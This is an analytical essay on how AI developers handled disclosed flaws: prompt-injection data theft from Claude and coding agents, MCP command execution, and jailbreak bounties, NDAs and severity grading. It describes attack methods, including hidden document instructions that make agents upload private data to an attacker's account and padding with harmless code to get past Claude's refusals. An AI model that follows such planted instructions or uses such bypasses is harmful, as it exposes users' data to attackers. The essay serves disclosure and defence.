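Both groups include large and small companies. Amazon and Microsoft fixed their flaws, and so did Sourcegraph and Cursor, which are far smaller. Google and OpenAI left flaws open, even though they had much larger security teams than Sourcegraph. Among the companies that left flaws open, size may have affected how they handled the reports. The three small ones stopped writing back, while Google and OpenAI closed some reports and gave no date for fixing others.

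A formal reporting programme doesn't explain the results either, because a good channel gets a report to an engineer, but somebody still has to decide that the repair is worth making. Amazon had scored 6 out of 20 in Jones's 2024 test, and its channel was still poor when Rehberger used it. He found an email address on Amazon Q's GitHub page, and after some discussion Amazon asked him to use its disclosure programme on HackerOne. That programme didn't cover Amazon's AI products, so he waited a few more days while Amazon added them, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*. Yet Amazon fixed the most serious flaw, which let an attacker run any command on a programmer's computer, 13 days after he reported it. Google, which had scored 20, had only partly repaired Jules after almost three months.

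Four of the seven fixed products received a CVE number, and Rehberger mentions none for the unfixed products. A company usually publishes a CVE number when it has a fix to announce, so the number may result from the fix rather than predict it. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in June, but MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) shows that the number was reserved only on 12 August, the day after Rehberger's post. Amazon fixed four flaws without assigning any CVE numbers.

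These cases give little support to the idea that companies are slower to repair unfinished products. Rehberger reported flaws in Jules while it was in beta, and Google still hadn't fully fixed them when it released the product to everyone. Microsoft patched the Copilot flaw even though the attack used a setting still labelled experimental. Amazon repaired Kiro within three weeks of its release, after Rehberger had attacked it on the first day (Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*).

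The results better match where the agent runs. All seven fixed products run on the programmer's computer, while ChatGPT, Codex, Jules and Devin run on remote machines. Security teams have decades of experience with attacks that take over a laptop. They may see less urgency in an attack on a temporary machine in a data centre, even if it holds passwords and private code. Windsurf is the clearest exception, since it runs on the programmer's computer and still went unfixed. OpenHands can run in either place.

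Companies are probably also less responsive when a fix would make their product less useful. Amazon stopped the most serious attack by requiring permission for one more command, which hardly affects customers. One of Rehberger's key recommendations for Devin was to block outside connections by default, which would make the agent less useful for tasks that require reading documentation or installing software. Cognition may have faced a hard choice, but it could still have told him that.

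### What publication changed

Publication led to more replies and public notices, but there is little evidence that it led to repairs. Five days after Rehberger's first post on OpenHands, the project's website published *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025), which called prompt injection a serious problem for autonomous agents like OpenHands and listed defences. The timing suggests that Rehberger's posts had some influence, but listing defences does not fix the flaws he found.

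Amazon changed its position on public notices more clearly. It had asked Rehberger to wait four weeks so that it could assign a CVE number to the command flaw. The day before he published, Amazon decided not to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise", according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*. He didn't understand the reasoning. His demonstration required only that a programmer ask Amazon Q about a file containing malicious text, and programmers routinely open files written by strangers.

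About seven weeks after those posts, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published a notice after all. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) names Rehberger's posts, tells customers which versions to install and thanks him, but stresses that the command attacks need an open chat and "intentional access to a malicious file". AWS also gives earlier dates than Rehberger for two of the fixes. It lists the fix for invisible text as released on 17 July, while he lists the problem as resolved on 8 August. He may have used the date on which Amazon told him about the fix. By 2026 Amazon was assigning CVE numbers to flaws in Amazon Q, as The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* shows.

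Cursor was quicker to tell its users. It had a fix ready in a week, credited Rehberger and released the fix before he published (Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*). MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) also appeared before his post and gave the flaw a severity of only 4.4 out of 10. The fix came in version 1.3, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) describes a similar leak through diagrams in version 1.6 and earlier. "Fixed" in the table therefore means that the company had blocked the attack Rehberger reported, though a variation could still work.

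Other researchers kept finding similar flaws. In December 2025, The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30 Flaws in AI* described attacks that combine prompt injection with ordinary features of code editors. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that one malicious title on a proposed code change could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secrets, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. None of the three companies published a notice, so their users were less likely to learn about the flaws than Cursor's users were.

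Windsurf's failure to answer Rehberger's reports may also have affected another company's customers. Google licensed Windsurf's technology in July 2025 and later released its own code editor, Antigravity. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes flaws in Antigravity that Rehberger had reported to Windsurf in May.

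## The Claude data-theft report closed as a safety issue

Anthropic fixed both of the flaws that Rehberger described in his August 2025 series, but it initially rejected a report he sent on 25 October. He had found that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, upload a user's private data to an attacker's account. Anthropic closed the ticket within about an hour, saying the problem was a matter of "model safety" and therefore out of scope. It reversed this decision on 30 October, after he had published his findings.

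### How the data got out

Claude can write and run code on a temporary machine. By default, Anthropic let the machine connect only to a short list of sites, mostly ones that programmers use to download software, and called this setting "Package managers only". In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger notes that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API, the address that programs use to reach the company's services. One of those services, the Files API, stores files for the account holder.

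To exploit this, an attacker hides instructions in a document and waits for the victim to ask Claude about it. Following the instructions, Claude looks up the victim's latest conversation, saves it as a file and runs a few lines of code to upload it. The instructions include the key to the attacker's account, so the file goes to that account instead of the victim's.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but then Claude started refusing, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious. Encoding the key didn't reliably help. He got past the refusals by adding a lot of harmless code, such as a line that prints "Hello, world".

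### Closed in an hour

The reply on HackerOne called the issue "explicitly out of scope". A hurried reader could have cited the exclusions for model behaviour in Anthropic's old rules. An hour is long enough to read the report but leaves little time to reproduce the attack. Rehberger doesn't say whether a HackerOne analyst or an Anthropic employee made the decision.

On 30 October Anthropic told the researcher that data-theft flaws like this one were in scope, and blamed a "process hiccup" for the closure. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* gives the same order of events. Publication probably led Anthropic to look again, although the company might have caught the mistake anyway. A researcher who accepted the first answer would have had no reason to write back.

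Anthropic could also have given a better reason for declining. Its documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger objected that people who kept the default setting might assume it was secure.

### Whether a tricked model is a security flaw

"Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," Rehberger wrote. By that definition, his report clearly concerned security, since it involved an attacker. The definition explains why he was annoyed, but it is less useful for sorting reports. A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware also involves an attacker, and most companies treat such jailbreaks as a safety matter.

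A more useful question is what a company would have to change to stop the attack. The attack needed a model that followed instructions in a stranger's text and a network permission that let data reach a stranger's account. Anthropic could train Claude to spot such instructions more often, but that would only lower the odds of a theft. If Claude resisted 99% of the time, an attacker who got 300 people to open the document would still have about a 95% chance of stealing data from at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, if the attempts are independent).

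Ordinary software enforces the permission. Rehberger suggested letting the temporary machine communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The upload would then fail every time, even if Claude followed the document's malicious instructions.

If the reviewer focuses on the stolen conversation, the report will go to engineers who control the network. If the reviewer focuses on the deceived model instead, it will go to the people who train the model, who may have no control over the network. The student's calendar report could be sent to the wrong team in the same way.

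Some tricks that fool an AI assistant can't be fixed by removing one of its permissions. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers and write replies, so engineers can't do much about a hidden line that makes it reply rudely. A company that treated every such trick as a separate defect would collect thousands of reports with the same cause and no specific repair, like an email provider that opened a ticket for every phishing message that fooled somebody. Rehberger's report was more useful because it identified a setting that Anthropic controlled.

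### The upload route after October

The flaw remained after Anthropic accepted that the report was in scope. In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent that does office work with the files on a user's computer. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed that the same upload worked in Cowork. In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file that is supposed to teach it how to analyse them. The Word file also contains instructions in white, one-point type. Cowork follows them and sends a loan estimate to the attacker without asking the user for approval.

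PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this attack. In another test, it got Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting hidden instructions, to leak customer records by the same route, so using a better model didn't make the network permission safe.

By then Anthropic had known about the route for about eleven weeks. PromptArmor wrote that the company had acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it. PromptArmor decided to publish because Anthropic was telling users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions, while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops. Anthropic at first stressed users' responsibility, then confirmed plans to change Cowork's virtual machine and how it interacts with the API, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

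On 18 March, *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) showed that the route also worked in an ordinary Claude.ai chat with no extra tools. Elad Luz, who leads research at Oasis Security, found that a link could fill Claude's message box with text the user couldn't see. The hidden text was a request for a tested example of a file upload. It suggested an old conversation about the user's health as sample content and described the attacker's key as a dummy that should fail. A flaw in Anthropic's website also let an attacker put the link behind a Google ad that displayed the genuine claude.com address.

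When Luz published, Anthropic had fixed the invisible text and was still working on the other two problems. In *Claudy Day*, Oasis Security thanks Anthropic for its responsiveness, so this report did not go unanswered.

Oasis later found links that opened Claude's desktop app and submitted a hidden prompt as soon as the user clicked. Anthropic stopped the automatic submission in version 1.1.2321 and dealt with the ad trick. But Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* still describes how Claude can upload files to an attacker's account, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a fix for that.

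So Anthropic repeatedly blocked the ways attackers delivered instructions, but the route for sending data out seems to have stayed open. This may be partly because the permission is useful. Luz accepts that code on the temporary machine can have legitimate reasons to call Anthropic's API. Removing the API's address from the list of permitted addresses would break such code, and telling a user's own key from a stranger's takes more work than deleting one entry.

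Anthropic did fix another way to steal data through Claude in July 2026. Claude's web-reading tool could open addresses the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site that told Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The links Claude opened revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. It didn't pay Paul, saying it had already found the problem internally, which an outside researcher can't check.

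### A design that Anthropic declined to change

Anthropic said that closing Rehberger's report was a mistake, but it deliberately refused to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and databases. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*.

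A developer can connect a tool by giving MCP's software a command that starts the tool as a program on the same computer. The software will run any command, including one that deletes files, and only afterwards returns an error if no tool has started. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, calls this a critical vulnerability that exposes up to 200,000 servers. OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's replies. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", turned down repeated requests to change it and didn't object to publication.

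Anthropic told OX that the design "does represent a secure default". The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) printed the sentence with an extra "not", which would make it an admission that the default was insecure. In OX's summary, Anthropic also defends the default as secure, so The Register's version is probably an error.

Anthropic had a reasonable case. The software is meant to start programs, and the danger arises when a developer lets a stranger choose the command. OX Security's technical account itself calls that "bad practice". LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) describes flexibility as the companies' main argument, since limiting what developers can run would make MCP less universal.

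OX's best evidence against this comes from Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. Its developers had tried to check the input by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got around these checks in one step, because one of the permitted commands has an option that runs any other command. Even careful developers can therefore get the checks wrong, and a fix in the shared software would reach all of them at once.

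But the Flowise case also points to a weakness in one of OX's proposals, a central list of permitted commands, which could fail in the same way unless it also restricted each command's options. Two of OX's other ideas look stronger. Developers could write out each command in full and let users choose only from those, or they could be required to turn on a setting with "unsafe" in its name before accepting any other command. The second idea would take little work and keep MCP flexible, while alerting developers who hadn't noticed the danger. Anthropic instead updated its security notes to recommend caution with this kind of connection.

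That left OX to report the problem to one project after another, in more than 30 disclosures. Three of the ten products in its published table had a patch. OX told LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool, on 11 January and kept trying to reach its maintainers, who first acknowledged the report directly 66 days later, on 18 March. Each patch protects only one product. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that a company that patches one product still gets the same default when it sets up a new MCP server.

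When Anthropic reports a flaw, it generally defers to the maintainer on its severity, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Its answer to OX is consistent with that. Anthropic also aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, and LangFlow went more than four times that long without replying.

The argument about configuration is weakest for Windsurf, the code editor whose maker had stopped answering Rehberger. OX showed that a malicious website could get Windsurf's agent to add a command to its own MCP settings and run it without any further action from the user. Cursor defended its version by saying that users must click to accept such a change, but Windsurf made the change without asking for approval.

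### "Nice catch", then no reward

In 2026, Google gave one researcher both answers about the same flaw. The flaw was in Config Connector, which isn't an AI system, but the case has an unusually complete record. Config Connector lets developers request cloud resources without their own cloud credentials, and carries out the requests through a shared account. On 8 March, Justin O'Leary reported that a developer with no cloud permissions could use this account to take over the organisation's entire Google Cloud if an administrator had given the account very broad powers.

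On 27 March a Google engineer replied "Nice catch!" to O'Leary's report, filed a bug and told him to review his payment details. Eleven days later an automated message told him that the software was working as intended and that he would get no reward. On 1 May, according to *ConfigConfusion* (O'Leary, 2026), Google told MITRE that it didn't believe the issue was a vulnerability. When O'Leary published on 18 June, Google's tracker still listed the report as accepted and top priority, with no fix.

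Google told Lyons (2026), in *Google told researcher 'Nice catch!' Then denied bug bounty*, that the attack works only if the organisation has made the shared account an administrator of everything. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, calls Google's position "technically accurate". The obvious fix, checking whether the developer has the relevant cloud permission, would defeat the product's purpose, which is to let developers work without a cloud identity. Varonis still faults the documentation, because few administrators would realise that two separate, reasonable-looking settings combine to allow a takeover. It adds that Amazon's and Microsoft's equivalents make it easier to limit the damage.

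The automated message also said that the product team might still fix the problem. Fixing a bug and paying for the report are separate decisions, and a company can sensibly do one without the other. But Google didn't explain to O'Leary how an accepted top-priority bug could also be intended behaviour. He found that Google had added Config Connector to the lowest tier of its public reward list 12 days after his report. This may have been a routine update, but the timing was bound to make him suspicious.

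Google is clearer about Antigravity, its AI code editor. By November 2025, as Willison noted, it had a public page listing data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues that it was working to fix and wouldn't pay researchers for reporting. Researchers can check the page before writing a report. By calling these "known issues", Google also admits that something is wrong, whereas a week or so earlier it had reportedly told a researcher that a data leak in Antigravity was "intended behaviour".

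### Fixes without a public notice

Aonan Guan's reports on three coding agents, which earned the small rewards mentioned earlier, show how a company can accept a flaw without telling its users. The agents run inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs in response to events such as a proposed code change. Guan put instructions in the titles and text of proposed changes and bug reports, and the agents published the project's secret keys. The table gives each company's response as reported in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026).

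| Agent | Company's answer | Change recorded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | Severity 9.4 out of 10, but "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | $100 |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | Accepted | None | $1,337 |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | Closed as a "known issue" it couldn't reproduce, then reopened | None, but "actively exploring" further restrictions | $500 |

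GitHub reopened the report after Guan reverse-engineered Copilot's code. He found a filter meant to keep secret keys away from the commands the agent ran, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that exposing the keys posed no significant risk. Such evidence from a product's own code is probably the best reply a researcher can give to "known issue" or "intended behaviour", but finding it requires skills that most people who notice a flaw don't have.

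The companies could fairly say that much of the risk depends on how a project is set up. By default, as Guan acknowledges, GitHub doesn't give secret keys to jobs triggered by changes from an outsider's copy of the project, so that kind of attack works only if somebody has chosen a riskier setting. The Copilot attack also needed a person to assign the malicious bug report to the agent, but the dangerous part of the report was invisible on the page, so that person couldn't have known it was there.

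According to The Next Web, Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, six months before he published. No update made users safe. Anthropic blocked one command to protect users' keys, but Guan points out that a different command reveals them. This is an argument for the three companies' decision not to issue notices, since a CVE notice usually tells people which update will make them safe. But users need a warning more when an update can't solve the problem, because only they can take the keys away from the agent. A change to the documentation reaches only those who happen to read it again.

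O'Leary described a worse case to Lyons. He said that earlier in 2026 Microsoft rejected his report of a flaw in a cloud backup service, then patched the flaw without a notice or a CVE number. If his account is right, Microsoft's records list a valid report as invalid, and its customers never learned they had been at risk.

### Lovable's outdated instructions

A judgement that something is "intended behaviour" can also be out of date. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product lets people build software by chatting with an AI, originally let anyone see the code and chat history of projects marked public. Many users thought "public" referred only to the finished app. Lovable removed this access during 2025 but accidentally restored it in February 2026 while changing its permission system. Some users had pasted passwords and keys into those chats.

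Researchers first reported the exposure through HackerOne on 22 February. HackerOne's reviewers closed the reports without passing them on, because Lovable's written guidance still described public chats as intended, according to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). On 20 April, 57 days after the first report, a researcher posted about the exposure on X, and Lovable shipped a fix within two hours.

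Lovable's first public statements repeated the reviewers' mistake. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the company denied a data breach and called the exposure "intentional behaviour". It then blamed its documentation, then HackerOne, and partly apologised later that day. Two days later, it accepted that it was responsible for giving HackerOne accurate information, thanked the researchers and said they "were let down by our process".

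The researcher's account differs on one point. In posts quoted by The Stack's *Lovable spews user data*, he said Lovable had marked a report of 3 March as triaged, then protected new projects and left existing ones exposed. If so, somebody at Lovable may have known about the problem weeks before the company says its security team did. The label alone doesn't prove this, since HackerOne's staff could have applied it. A later report of the same problem was closed as a duplicate.

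HackerOne's reviewers roughly followed Lovable's instructions. An outside reviewer under pressure to clear a queue can't easily tell that a product has changed since its maker wrote the instructions, and has no authority to change those instructions if a researcher disagrees. Lovable said it would retrain the reviewers, have its own security team re-examine all reports, and update the guidance automatically whenever a product change affects access to users' data.

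## Reports of universal jailbreaks: silence, secrecy agreements and private grading

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak he had found. The email included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply, according to the essay on jailbreak disclosure that he and Gleave published in August 2026.

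Barton-Cooper had used the address that xAI's bounty rules list for reporting problems with its models. Six months earlier, GitGuardian had got an answer within 12 hours from a safety address at xAI, probably the same one. Fewer people may have been reading the inbox by October, or whoever opened the email may not have known which team should get a jailbreak report.

This is Barton-Cooper's own account, and xAI may have acted without telling him. Newer versions of Grok resisted the jailbreak much better when he tested them, but he couldn't confirm that his email was a reason. He had also tried to tell the other developers whose models were affected. Some fixed the problem, while others released new models on which the jailbreak still worked.

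Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, does get replies, but they often contain an argument about severity and no promise to act. Even FAR.AI has had to contact people it knew on the relevant teams to draw attention to a finding, and most researchers don't have such contacts.

Both men have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper is the researcher xAI ignored, and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, so it could gain work from the changes they propose. Gleave also has a reason to hold back criticism, because OpenAI is one of the companies that let FAR.AI test models before release. The essay doesn't identify which developers disputed which findings, so outsiders can't check who was right. The best third-party record of one jailbreak being reported to many developers is still the April 2025 notice from CERT/CC, which includes only DeepSeek's reply in full.

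### The routes open in 2026

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties for biological jailbreaks with the other routes.

| Route | Open to | Covers | Payment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks, biology | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks, biology | Up to $35,000 | NDA |
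| Anthropic, public form | Anyone | Universal jailbreaks, biology | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Anyone | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | None | No NDA, but agreed timing |
| Google, feedback button | Any user | Individual answers | None | None |
| xAI, safety address | Anyone | Problems with its models | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounties to run all year instead of for a month or two at a time. OpenAI had already moved in this direction. It took applications for its GPT-5 bounty for only three weeks in 2025, but on 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, with rolling applications, and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. It dropped GPT-5.5 from the programme after 27 July, so a jailbreak that works only on that model no longer earns a reward, even if people still use the model.

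For the round that opened in April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* asked researchers for one prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The full reward was for the first person to succeed. OpenAI offered smaller awards for partial success at its discretion, and promised nothing specific to a second person who succeeded with a different prompt.

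Anthropic's programme is older. When the company announced it in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. At the time, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and hacking. The top reward has since more than doubled, but the main programme now covers only biology. Accepted researchers get free access to a model with the current safeguards, along with the harmful questions they must get it to answer.

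A jailbreak that produced only chemical weapons instructions would therefore fall outside both companies' paid programmes, although OpenAI's 2025 rounds included chemistry. A universal jailbreak would probably get a model to answer the biological questions too.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for universal biological jailbreaks that didn't mention having to join a programme. Their criticism is fairer when applied to OpenAI, whose public safety programme excludes jailbreaks. Someone who uses Anthropic's form could still be left waiting, like Barton-Cooper, because the company doesn't promise to reply by any date.

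Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks is much more open. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also said the company was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which would keep reports sent to those channels from going unread.

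### What happens when someone presses Google's button

Google relies on the feedback tools inside its products. It has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. Google also has a separate form for legal complaints, where it asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that it may take no action.

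Both tools are meant for complaints about a particular answer, not for reporting a method. Google's reviewers may be able to work out the method if they can see the whole conversation. But the user has nowhere to explain that the same wording works for hundreds of other requests, and the reviewers would have to find this report among complaints from people who just disliked an answer.

Making a model resist every jailbreak may take years, but blocking a particular one can be much quicker. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards that stop Anthropic's Fable 5 model from helping with hacking. Less than three weeks after the US government acted on their report, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

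That fix also made the classifier block harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was also under extreme pressure, because the government's export controls had led it to withdraw the model. A company that received a new jailbreak every day couldn't respond to each one like this, but it could look for jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness and block them together.

### Secrecy that outlasts the fix

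Researchers who join Anthropic's biological programme may disclose that it exists and that they take part. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or to describe the test questions or the safeguards. Anthropic may publish the data they submit, with no further obligation to them. OpenAI states, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

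Some secrecy is necessary. Attackers usually need skill and time to turn a published software flaw into an attack, but someone with no training can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot. The company also has to protect its test questions, because if they leaked, a developer could train a model to refuse those particular questions and appear to have solved the problem.

Secrecy may be reasonable even after a fix. A classifier that blocks one version of a jailbreak may miss a variation, so describing the original could help someone find one that works. The original may also still work on other companies' models, so publishing a method that no longer works on Claude could help people misuse Grok.

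That last point is also the best argument against the NDAs as written. If a jailbreak works on several models, the other developers need to know about it, but a researcher who has signed may not be free to tell them. Gleave and Barton-Cooper call this legally ambiguous, and also object that the agreements prevent researchers from telling governments. An NDA could keep the prompt from the public while letting the researcher warn the companies that need to fix it, but neither company's published terms make that exception.

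The order in which a researcher sends reports could therefore matter. If she finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini and joins Anthropic's programme before telling Google, she may need Anthropic's permission to warn Google. Telling Google first would at least get the warning out before she signed anything. A researcher who cares about safety shouldn't have to plan around this, and many wouldn't think of it until after they had signed.

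Removing the NDAs wouldn't solve the whole problem. Longpre and Appel say many researchers who report a flaw tell only one developer, and most of them presumably never signed an NDA.

Anthropic accepts more openness about ordinary security flaws. Its rules allow researchers to report similar problems to other organisations, and it promises never to try to restrict this. When Anthropic itself reports a flaw, it aims to publish the details within weeks.

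Gleave and Barton-Cooper think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is so much more open about hacking than about biology. The timing supports this explanation, since Anthropic announced the open programme on the day the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. But biology may also deserve more secrecy, because software companies can patch the flaws a jailbroken model finds, while nobody can quickly protect people from a new pathogen. Outside pressure is therefore probably a better explanation for the hacking programme's existence than for the biological programme's secrecy.

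NDAs may also put off some of the people these programmes need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A Hacker News user called the subject of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty "very much within my areas of interest" but said an NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many skilled researchers stay away, but OpenAI and Anthropic could help by publishing how many people they invite and how many decline to sign.

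### The company as judge

Anthropic judges biological jailbreaks according to its "sole criteria and discretion". It scores the detail and accuracy of the model's answers with an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. A researcher who receives $5,000 instead of $35,000 can't check the calculation, and the NDA prevents her from asking an outside expert to look at the jailbreak.

The company has an incentive to grade a jailbreak's severity low, because a high grade costs it money and means admitting that someone broke safeguards it may have advertised. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since they earn more money and attention if others think a jailbreak is serious. A dispute over severity alone is therefore poor evidence that the company is acting in bad faith.

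Two disputes over Fable 5 show how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a reported jailbreak is real. Soon after the model's release in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and said they showed useful answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help. The company may well have been right, but few readers could tell from screenshots whether the chemistry would help someone make a weapon.

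The other dispute was over Amazon's report, which led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It argued that the technique had revealed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, and described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" in an interview with The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

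A critic of secrecy in bug bounties supported the low severity grade that Anthropic gave to a jailbreak of its own model. Anthropic chose the reviewer, so this was weaker than a fully independent review. The lack of an agreed standard can also hurt companies. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of business partly because it had no accepted way to show a government that the finding was minor.

### A public scale for severity

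The draft scale that Anthropic published after this episode runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A grader scores the jailbreak on four questions: how much more it lets attackers do than the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total determines the level. Graders can raise the level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it.

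If a jailbreak scores zero on the first question, grading stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

This is a sensible way to measure extra danger. But if a jailbroken Grok can already do something, a jailbreak that gets Claude to do it may add little to what attackers have. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, though it doesn't say whether graders should assume those models are jailbroken too. If they should, poor safeguards at one company would lower the grades of jailbreaks of other companies' models.

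The question about how easily attackers can find a jailbreak creates a different problem. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. These scores are accurate, since the public jailbreak is more dangerous today. But if engineers fix the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, a researcher who posts hers on X may get a faster response than one who reports it privately. Anthropic could avoid this by also scoring each jailbreak as if it had leaked, and using the higher score to decide what to fix.

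Anthropic's draft covers only hacking, and the company still does the grading. But a researcher can now work out her own score and point to the line where she disagrees, which she can't do with the private biological rubric. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a shared rating system modelled on CVSS. Its ratings depend on the capability a jailbreak provides, its scope and how easily people can use it.

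FAR.AI has tried grading the companies from outside. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

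| Model | Result | Developer pays for some universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated cost above $14,000 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated cost above $14,000 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Found for under $300 | No |
| Grok 4.5 | Found for $24 in hacking, $58 across all areas | No |

The costs assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools and puts in little effort. Failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove a model safe, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard also compares whole models, so it can't settle whether a particular report deserved $5,000 or $35,000.

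The two developers with bounties had the two strongest models in the test. Four models are too few to establish that bounties made the models safer, and strong safeguards may instead have made the bounties affordable. A developer with strong safeguards can offer $35,000 for each new way around them because it expects few valid claims. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on the two weakest models, and paying $35,000 for each of 200 would cost $7 million. This could explain why a company with weak safeguards doesn't offer a similar bounty, but the company could still reply to people who report jailbreaks.

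### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the silence

Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that companies may ignore reports because they fear being sued. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee. If an xAI employee had written back to Barton-Cooper and called his jailbreak serious, a victim's lawyer could later use the email to show that the company knew of the danger.

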